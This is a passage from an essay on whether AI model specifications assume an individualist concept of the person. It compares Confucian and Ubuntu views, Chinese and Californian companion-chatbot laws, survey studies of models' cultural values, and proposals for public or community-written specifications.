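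But the drafters weren't all Western. P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat, playwright and educator, was vice-chair of the Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt. When an early draft named reason as the mark of human beings, Chang thought this was incomplete. He proposed adding a sense of other people, which he translated literally from Chinese as "two-man-mindedness" and also explained as sympathy. He was referring to *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness, whose written character combines the signs for "person" and "two".

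The drafters accepted Chang's point but chose the word "conscience", so Article 1 describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". This lost much of the meaning of *ren*, which nobody can practise without other people, because in English a conscience is an inner voice that someone can obey alone. Part of Chang's meaning remains in the article's next words, that people should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood.

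Chang also helped to keep the article from naming God or nature as the source of human rights. He reminded the other delegates that China had a large share of the world's people, whose traditions differed from those of the Christian West. He preferred a text that people could accept for their own reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a parallel UNESCO inquiry, likewise reported that its members agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

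Chang's presence doesn't prove that people in China endorsed the text, any more than Roosevelt's proves that Americans did. Chang had studied at Columbia University, and the government he represented lost the Chinese civil war the following year. A document's assumptions also have to be judged from its content, not from where it came from.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights combines individual and communal ideas of the person. Most of its rights belong to individuals, and Article 16 requires the free consent of both spouses to a marriage, so parents can't impose one. But the same article calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society", and Article 29 says that everyone has duties to the community and that people can fully develop their personalities only there. Article 29 is close to Gyekye's view of the person, but nothing in Locke's definition, which mentions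 nobody else, gives a reason to include it.

People can also defend the rights from a relational view of the person, as Metz does when he uses Ubuntu to support South Africa's Bill of Rights. Other relational thinkers are warier of rights, as Kim and Strudler are of rights for robots. On balance, a developer can cite the Declaration without adopting an individualist view of the person, but in doing so it sides with individuals against families and communities that would coerce them.

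Citing the Declaration also settles less than the Integrity Institute's writers seem to hope. It would rule out a chatbot that helped the woman's parents lock up her passport, but it can't determine how hard the chatbot should press her to think about their old age, because she has the right either to leave or to stay.

### Companion rules in China and California

Laws on companion chatbots offer a better comparison between societies because governments wrote them about the same kind of product at about the same time. In December 2025, China released a draft regulation aimed at addiction and other psychological harms from humanlike AI (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, published the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026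 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The measures took effect on 15 July.

California acted earlier. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, in October 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and maintain protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The law also requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and gives minors additional protection.

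The table compares the two, using these sources and several other summaries. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) gives the stated aims of the Chinese Measures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the concerns behind them, and Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* covers liability. For California, Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) gives the aims, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is the source for the point about lawsuits.

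| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026; annual reports start on 1 July 2027 |
| Main concerns | Emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm | Users misled about what they are talking to; harmful content |
| Groups of special concern | Minors and older adults | Minors |
| Interests the rules protect | National security, the public interest, and the rights of individuals and organisations | Users |
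| Consequences for companies | Liability for breaking the rules | Injured individuals can sue |

In the row on protected interests, China's rules put national security and the public interest beside the individual, while California's are about the user. A state that claims authority over its citizens isn't applying a relational concept of the person, even though this row looks like the strongest evidence of a cultural divide. Confucian role ethics concerns what particular people owe one another, and Ubuntu requires solidarity, which a government can't supply. The security clause also has a practical reason. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, lists cybersecurity and information security among the risks of these services, and any government might worry about a company that stores millions of people's secrets.

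The Measures also concern individuals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* classes Article 16 as a provision on users' rights. The right to sue in California isn't good evidence of a theory of persons, because American law often enforces consumer protection that way.

China's concern for older adults hints more strongly at a relational view of the person. It recalls Bell and Wang's cute robot, and regulators had a relational reason if they were worried about children leaving the care of their parents to a machine. But they may equally have been worried about fraud and dementia, which would concern an individualist just as much. A law clearly based on a relational view would count the children's loss as a harm or give relatives some standing of their own, and none of the summaries describes such a provision in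 either place.

Summaries of California's law emphasize disclosure, while those of China's emphasize dependence. Mill's arguments about poison labels and alcohol sellers support both kinds of rule, and Confucian and Ubuntu thinkers have their own reasons to support them. The Global Dialogues suggest that protecting minors is also popular in many places. Much of the overlap between the laws probably comes from lawmakers facing similar products and harms.

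A sharper difference could appear with an adult who knows her chatbot is an AI, isn't in crisis, and still prefers it to her family. Once the 24-year-old woman understood that she was talking to an AI, California's duty to disclose would do nothing more for her, but a concern with dependence would still apply. OpenAI is closer to China on this point than to its home state of California, because its root rule against encouraging isolation and reliance also covers well-informed adults. This doesn't prove that Chinese regulators or OpenAI hold a relational view of the person, since a paternalist can restrict what an adult does for her own good while thinking of her as entirely separate from other people.

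## Whose values do trained models express, and can users shift them?

Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that a specification describes, so researchers ask models survey questions and compare their answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as divorce, God and military rule. They also try to change the models' answers, for instance by writing in Chinese or saying where the user lives.

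### Early tests of GPT

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries). The resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income (0.85), so GPT may have answered as much like people in rich countries as like people in Western ones.

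Atari and colleagues also asked GPT 1,100 times to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". Westerners tend to mention personal traits, such as being hard-working, while people in many other places more often mention their roles and relatives. GPT's lists consisted mostly of traits. If newer models represent the average person in the same way, OpenAI's instruction to assume that an unknown user is "an average, reasonable human being" has an individualist slant that isn't apparent from its wording.

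*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five versions of GPT on ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. All five versions landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10).

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought the three newest versions' answers closer to people's real answers for 71% to 81% of 107 countries and territories. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan to 0.36 but increased its distance from Finland to 2.43.

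### Claude compared with 90 countries

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey items. Claude answered each survey question five times. Few users ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood also gave Claude a request for advice on the subject of each item. For the item on whether homosexuality is justifiable, the request came from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. The grandparents wanted the parent to tell him it was wrong. Pourdavood chose items on which countries disagree strongly, so the results don't apply to subjects on which most countries agree.

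Claude gave usable answers to 52 survey items. Its answers correlated most strongly with the average answers in Germany (0.861), the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844), and most weakly with those in Libya (0.284). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.769. The exact order is uncertain with so few items, and the 95% confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap.

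On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. The table shows five of those 31 items.

| Item | Scale | Claude | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 10 | 1.12 | 9.02 |
| Death penalty | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.67 | 7.18 |
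| Parents beating children | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.23 | 6.01 |
| Men make better leaders | 1 to 4 (strongest disagreement) | 4 | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours | 1 (objects) or 2 (doesn't object) | 2 | 1.01 | 1.64 |

### Why one respondent can lie beyond every average

Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions "that no human population holds". This is true of national averages, but it is easy to misread as meaning that hardly anyone agrees with Claude. Suppose that 80% of a country's people answer 10 on some question and 20% answer 5. The average is then

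0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

A woman there who answers 10 is above the national average, even though four out of five of her compatriots give the same answer. A country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10, so anyone who chooses the end of a scale will almost always be beyond every national average, however common that choice is.

Eight of the items ask whether the respondent would object to having a certain group as neighbours, and the only possible answers are 1 and 2. The average for any country that isn't unanimous lies between those numbers, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range. These items could account for up to eight of the 31.

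Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude is. A broader measure in the same paper suggests that they do. On "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and personal freedom, Claude scored 1.88, close to the 1.87 of Denmark, the highest-scoring country.

The consistency of Claude's answers may matter more than how extreme they are. Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 items, even at a setting that allows its answers to vary widely. Danes disagree about the death penalty, so someone in Denmark who asks several friends about it will probably hear several opinions, while people who ask Claude will mostly get the same one.

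### Naming a country barely changes Claude's advice

To test whether users can shift the advice, Pourdavood began each request with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. A copy of Claude then rated the values implied by the replies on the original survey scales. A human coder who checked 40 of the 715 replies nearly always agreed with its ratings.

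Naming the country had little effect. The average shift ranged from a *d* of −0.17 for Bangladesh to 0.09 for France, and its mean size was 0.108, about half of what psychologists call a small effect. Upward and downward shifts can cancel out in such averages, but in three-quarters of the comparisons for which Pourdavood had national survey data, Claude's position did not change at all. When it did change, it moved towards the country's actual average 60% of the time.

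Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in 3.5% of its replies. It presented several views and leaned towards one in 61%, and gave a clear recommendation in 30%. It was most directive on gender and family questions, giving a clear recommendation in 80% of replies and never deferring.

A developer with a relational view of the person might see this as a failure to listen. I think the evidence for that is weaker than it looks, partly because an adviser can favour a view and still leave the decision to the user, as Mill wanted. The coding doesn't distinguish advice that respects the user's decision from advice that presses her to change it.

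Users from the same country can also hold different beliefs. A parent in Egypt who asks how to respond to a gay son may be asking because they disagree with their neighbours. If Claude became less supportive of the son after learning where the family lived, it would be assuming that the parent held the average view in Egypt.

The survey scales can also miss changes in advice that matter a lot to a family. Claude might warn the Egyptian parent about legal danger and discuss which relatives can keep a secret, without changing its position on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Pourdavood's main measure would record no shift, although the advice would be quite different from what a Swedish parent needs.

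### Is the constitution responsible?

Pourdavood suggests that Anthropic's constitution pushes Claude toward extreme answers on the survey's scales. Some of its principles ask the model to choose the "least discriminatory" reply or the one that "most supports" equality, and a model that applies them consistently would tend to choose 10 out of 10 over 9. This explanation is plausible, and two checks suggest that the values come from training rather than from the wording of the test. Removing the survey instructions raised refusals from 15% to 44% but hardly changed the answers Claude did give. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet 4.

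But the constitution is only one part of training, and Pourdavood accepts that the experiment can't separate the constitution's influence from that of the training text and human feedback. To separate them, researchers would need a copy of Claude trained without the constitution, or with a different one. OpenAI's models, which were trained without Anthropic's constitution, are a rough substitute, and they had a similar profile. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4o to Finland.

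The study also can't show how Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, affects a model. The two Claude models in the study date from May and October 2025, and Pourdavood matched the survey items to principles from a 2022 paper.

The survey also measures attitudes rather than concepts of the person. Someone can oppose the death penalty and army rule, and welcome gay neighbours, while holding an individualist, a Confucian or an Ubuntu view of the person. Metz's theory gives strong reasons to condemn a family that drives out a gay son. One item, on whether people have a duty to have children, comes closer to relational duties, and the two Claude models' scores on it differed noticeably (3.2 for Sonnet and 5.0 for Haiku).

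### Chinese models, American answers

If Anthropic's constitution were the main cause of Claude's Western profile, models from Chinese companies should have quite different profiles. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Claude and GPT. The models answered a questionnaire about moral intuitions and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax cheating are justifiable. The study compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

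All 20 models answered the World Values Survey questions more like American respondents than Chinese ones. Their similarity to the Americans was higher by about 0.30, on a measure that runs from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, also narrowed the gap only slightly.

Like Americans, the models gave especially high ratings to statements about protecting others from harm. They also judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suspect that one cause is English text, which makes up about half of the web. Another may be that developers everywhere train their models to be harmless and have similar ideas of harm. Some Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American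 ones.

These explanations are speculative because developers reveal little about their training data. But the result makes it hard to attribute Claude's values mainly to Anthropic's constitution, since most models already lean the same way. The constitution could still push Claude further in that direction.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found contrary evidence by comparing models with national scores on dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as how readily people accept unequal power. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, closely matched China on every dimension. DeepSeek resembled the American models on acceptance of unequal power and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. The study concludes that the two Chinese models together reflect Chinese values, but an average of two such different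 models is a poor guide to Chinese models in general. Haslett and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen, and both answered more like Americans, so whether a model seems Chinese evidently depends on the test.

### Do models become more interdependent in Chinese?

Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang reported in 2025 that a single model can lean towards either kind of self depending on the language of the question. MIT Sloan (2025), the business school where Lu teaches, quoted him as saying that generative AI "is not culturally neutral". *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the team gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tasks 100 times each in English and Chinese.

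In one task, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person and someone close to them, such as a relative or colleague. Both models chose circles that overlapped more when the question was in Chinese, and they also gave more collectivist answers to written questions. In Chinese they explained people's behaviour more by circumstances and less by personality, and were more likely to predict change, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults. When choosing an insurance slogan, they favoured family protection in Chinese and personal peace of mind in English.

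Lu and Zhang call the effects medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards can mislead when applied to a model. A model's answers can vary so little that even a slight shift produces a sizeable *d*.

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o assessed a friend who might be depressed. It rated the depression at 68.2 on average when the message was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. That 1.5-point difference gives a *d* of about 0.4, though no user would notice it. The language had a larger effect on whether GPT-4o would recommend a therapist, with average ratings of 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. A nine-point gap could plausibly affect the advice someone receives.

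Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, doubt that the effect Lu and colleagues found is stable. They point out that each task in the earlier study had only 4 to 12 items. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and tested eight newer models, half of them Chinese. The language of the question had no overall effect in any of them. A few models shifted on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. In an extra experiment that reused the circles, only ERNIE 4.5 still answered differently in the two languages.

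Sun and Wang's study isn't a strict replication. They had to write new items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they also made the models justify each answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models in both Chinese and English to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this experiment was unlikely to find a difference between the languages. Even so, the newer models' results on the other tasks suggest that Lu and colleagues' finding holds only for particular models and questions.

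Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, reached a similar view after testing GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and two image generators. They made 18 comparisons with known differences or similarities between East Asians and North Americans, such as how many objects people include in a landscape. Changing the language matched the human pattern in 8 comparisons, contradicted it in 7 and made no difference in 3. Switching from an American to a Chinese model did no better, matching the pattern in 7, contradicting it in 9 and making no difference in 2. They also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, as evidence that the format of a question can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between human cultures.

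### Four ways to bring in a country

In the most recent of these tests, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several things a user might try. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of country and language. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but the four tested here are much closer to current ones than GPT-4 is.

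The researchers measured the gap between each model's ordinary English answer and the answers of people in a given country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. They then asked the question in a language spoken in that country (French for Canada, for example), either alone or with one of three additions. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed. Negative numbers mean the gap widened.

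| Model | Language alone | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone altered many answers but on the whole brought them no closer to its speakers' answers. Even the most effective wording closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the gap can never close, because each model gives a single answer and people within a country disagree.

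The results also weaken the case against the constitution. When users said where they were from, GPT-5.4's answers moved even less towards those of the users' compatriots than Claude's did. Pourdavood's finding that Claude's advice barely shifts may therefore apply to chatbots in general, although the two studies used different tasks.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini apparently contain more information about national values than their answers reflect when a user names her country. This is reasonable, because a user who says she is from Jordan has not asked what Jordanians think. If she does want to know, asking directly will work better, but the answer may still be crude. The models were best at predicting answers about religion and much worse on trust in institutions. For example, GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Predictions improved the most for countries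 such as Jordan and the least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the necessary corrections were smaller and subtler.

Building a model for one region doesn't automatically solve this. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small models made for speakers of Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and the Arabic model's predictions were further from the real answers than the ordinary English answers were.

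All these experiments used a language or a country as the cue. The 24-year-old woman with the job offer could say something much more informative, such as "in my family we make these decisions together, and I want to keep it that way". A chatbot could act on that without guessing from her nationality. Pourdavood expects that richer descriptions of a user's norms might shift Claude more than the name of a country did. Trying this would be a much better test of whether a model can work with a relational view of the person when a user holds one.

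### Speech levels and pronouns

Even if a chatbot's values stay the same, language can still affect how it relates to a user. An English-speaking chatbot can leave its standing vague because it calls everyone "you". In Korean, verb endings show the relationship between speaker and hearer. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which prepares material for a bank's customer-service chatbot, lists six levels of speech. Four are formal and depend on social position, though two of these are falling out of use. The other two are for people who have some intimacy.

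A developer therefore has to choose a level or let the model choose. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, treats a formal style as suitable for greetings and safety alerts, and describes a friendlier but still respectful style as a common default for AI assistants. Close friends and family use the casual *hae* style with one another.

These choices affect deference, intimacy and self-presentation at once. If the 24-year-old woman wrote in Korean and her chatbot drifted into the casual style over several months, it would be talking like a friend or a sister without claiming to be one. A Confucian who objects to calling a chatbot a friend should object to this too. If she wrote casually and the chatbot stayed respectful, it would sound like her junior, which might suit Bell and Wang, who want AI to rank below people. A respectful style need not be cold, and the chatbot could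 wait for her to suggest a more casual one, as a polite acquaintance would.

Pronouns raise the same issue in other languages. A chatbot has to choose between *tu* and *vous* in French, and between *du* and *Sie* in German. Japanese has several words for "I", and one of them, *boku*, would make a chatbot sound like a boy or a man.

Politeness may also distort the experiments on language. Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts address the model with the familiar *tú* form in Spanish, the polite *vous* in French and the familiar *nǐ* in Chinese. A researcher who switches from French to Spanish therefore changes both the language and the apparent relationship between user and model. A cleaner experiment would stay within Korean and ask for the same advice in casual and formal speech. If a model deferred more to users who wrote formally, some of the apparent cultural difference in deference would be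 a response to politeness.

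## Should there be one specification for everyone or several?

If a model specification fits one idea of the person better than others, its developer has four broad options. The developer can keep a single document and try to make it acceptable to everyone. It can let the public revise that document. It can set minimum requirements for all users and let other defaults vary by place. Or it can let communities write their own specifications.

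Calling any of these "pluralist" explains little. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of what a model should do when people disagree from the question of whose judgments define success. When the 24-year-old woman asks about the job abroad, a chatbot could set out several views of what she owes her parents, or adopt whichever view she asks for. It could also give each view as often as people in some population hold it, but then the advice she gets would depend on chance. That population might be the whole world, her country or a smaller group, and if developers don't specify it, they can always find one that the model matches.

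### Principles that people accept for different reasons

The philosophical case for a single specification comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that developers shouldn't try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if they found it, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He wants them to look for principles that people with different beliefs can each accept as fair.

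The American philosopher John Rawls called agreement among people who hold different moral views an overlapping consensus. A Confucian and a follower of Mill can both accept a ban on torture without agreeing on why torture is wrong. Maritain reported similar agreement in the UNESCO inquiry into human rights. Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for AI because people have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points.

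Another of Rawls's ideas may help where people don't yet agree. He imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe. He suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want it to leave room for human control. Someone who didn't know whether she was the daughter or the mother might choose a chatbot that asks what the parents need but won't help them force their daughter to stay. A Confucian role ethicist would find the exercise odd, though, because people would have to forget the relationships that make them who they are.

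A single specification also has practical advantages. Critics everywhere can read and object to the same text, and a user's protection doesn't depend on the country she writes from.

The main weakness of a single specification based on shared principles is vagueness. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but don't settle what an AI should prioritise, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. People may also agree on a word like "fairness" and mean different things by it. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles that found convergence on five, including transparency and privacy. But few of the documents came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia, and interpretations of the shared principles differed. He concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Until there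 is one, developers have to fill the gaps, and their choices become the default for the whole world.

### Asking the public

Letting the public revise the document could correct some of those choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this with Anthropic's help, asking 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

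The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. They used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. A statement supported by everyone in group A but only 40% of group B scores 0.40, however large A is. So a small group can block a rule it strongly dislikes. The lowest score among the statements in the final document was about 0.72.

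Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability and religion, and did about as well at mathematics and language. This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable.

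Huang and colleagues' experiment with a publicly written constitution is less encouraging about disagreements over the concept of the person. One proposed statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, because the two groups of participants disagreed about both. Under the public's principles, the model should respect human autonomy and also help communities flourish together, but there is no guidance for when these conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. A method that keeps only what both sides accept will tend to leave out what individualist and relational views disagree about.

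The choice of public also matters. American participants gave little support to the statement that AI should have emotion, whereas most Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey wanted an AI with feelings. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The American public's version had none, even though the researchers had put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the vote. Consulting the public in only one country can therefore produce a document with fewer principles about respecting people elsewhere.

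### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec itself. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

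That average could hide a large cultural divide. Suppose that three-quarters of participants agreed with the model 90% of the time and the remaining quarter only 50% of the time. The overall figure would still be

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

The English requirement may also have left out the people most likely to disagree. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but a grandmother in rural Gansu who speaks only Chinese couldn't have taken part.

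The figure also measures agreement with how one model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that it had already trained this model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. People may have agreed as much with what the model had learned from earlier raters as with the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about situations they didn't cover.

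OpenAI says that disagreements among participants in the exercise reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that future work could define several defaults. It adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and set others aside after internal review, but did not check its final proposals with the participants. Gabriel would want that check, because he thinks a real consensus has to last after people have seen the principles in practice.

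Public consultation can reveal what a small team has overlooked, and it gives users some claim to have shaped the rules. But somebody has to combine conflicting answers into one text, and their method can determine whose wishes that text includes.

### How averaging can erase a minority

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same OpenAI exercise that shows how this happens. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps, for each prompt, up to four compatible criteria that have the highest average ratings and don't repeat one another. The researchers warn that the core version often reflects the biases of "dominant perspectives" among the participants.

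In an invented example of what can go wrong, people rate two criteria for a reply to the woman with the job offer, and they fall into groups of 70% and 30%.

| Criterion | Rating by the 70% | Rating by the 30% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let her decide for herself | +8 | −6 | 3.8 |
| Ask what her family needs | 0 | +9 | 2.7 |

The first criterion averages 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.8, and the second, asking about her family, averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. A rule that keeps only the criterion with the higher average drops the question about her family. The minority then loses what it cares about most, with no benefit to the majority, which had no objection to the question. The chatbot could easily have asked about her family and then left the decision to her.

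Keeping four criteria makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. If everyone gives +3 to three bland criteria, such as keeping the reply short, those three and "let her decide" fill all four places.

Huang and colleagues' scoring rule would block a criterion the minority dislikes, but it might also block the one the minority wants. Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller agree with "let her decide", which gives a score of about 0.10. If 30% of the larger group and 95% of the smaller agree with "ask what her family needs", that scores about 0.29. Both are far below the 0.72 needed to pass. A criterion such as "ask who else the decision affects" might get agreement from 80% of the larger group and 95% of the smaller, and would pass with 0.76. The rule therefore encourages people to look for wording that both sides can accept, which is close to what Gabriel recommends.

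These choices affect the trained model as well as the document. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied who gave feedback and how researchers combined conflicting ratings, and found that both changed the results of training.

In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues found that the core version of CoVal predicted how the crowd ranked new replies about as well as the full version did. This suggests that the core version reflects what the majority wants. But the crowd's ranking was an average, so the test couldn't show what a minority had lost.

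One of the dataset's real prompts, which comes closer to the conflicts between families and their members, is from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under one core criterion, the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a religiously conservative parent might reject. GPT-5 Thinking met all four criteria with a reply that included one script for parents who agree and another for parents with traditional religious beliefs. Both kinds of family could use the reply, and the traditional script still had the parent tell the child that their love didn't depend on the answer. A single document can therefore serve people with conflicting beliefs quite well if it lets the model offer alternatives openly.

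### A shared minimum with local defaults

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out a policy close to the third option. The Spec's red lines apply everywhere, so no local version may help with persecution or mass surveillance. In OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the reply must state what kind of information is missing and why. The company's first pilot is a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

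A shared minimum protects people from the worst abuses while letting an AI's manner vary between schools and families. A Korean version could use a suitable speech level, and an Estonian tutor could teach algebra in the order pupils there learn it. Neither the minimum nor these adaptations require people to agree on what a person is.

Gabriel gives three reasons why local principles need a shared minimum. First, some societies support practices that oppress people, and governing a territory shouldn't give anyone the right to decide how AI treats everyone in it. Second, decent people with different moral outlooks come into conflict across borders, and separate rules won't resolve those conflicts. Third, AI may be hard to divide by country, as the internet has been.

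The main drawback is that the developer still has to take a position on the old disagreement when deciding what belongs in the minimum. If the developer includes an adult's right to make the final decision about her own work, they side with Mill and Gyekye against anyone who thinks her community may overrule her. If they leave that right out, a local version could let the AI pressure her to obey.

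OpenAI has not settled this either. It says that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values", but its rule for consumer products lists only language and tone as things that may vary. Asking what the woman's family needs is a choice about what deserves her attention, not a matter of tone or fact. Concepts of the person differ most over choices of this kind.

### Documents written by communities

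Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make a detailed case for going further. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they doubt that communities will ever agree on what flourishing is. They argue that any company or government that defined it for everyone would become paternalistic or authoritarian.

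One proposal is for local communities, professional bodies and other groups to write their own modules on top of a general model. Companies and charities could offer modules too. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity. Members would be free to leave a group, or to copy its module and change it.

This option is attractive because people could start from their own concepts of the person. An Ubuntu association could tell its AI to treat a user's decision as involving others from the outset, without first persuading a company in San Francisco to add a clause. Schmer-Galunder complains that developers build in a single idea of the person, and this option would address that complaint better than any adjustment to a central document could.

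Training a model towards a particular country's values is harder than it sounds. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested how far training can do this. They used answers from a large international survey to generate about 500,000 training examples for 20 countries, then trained versions of a small open model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

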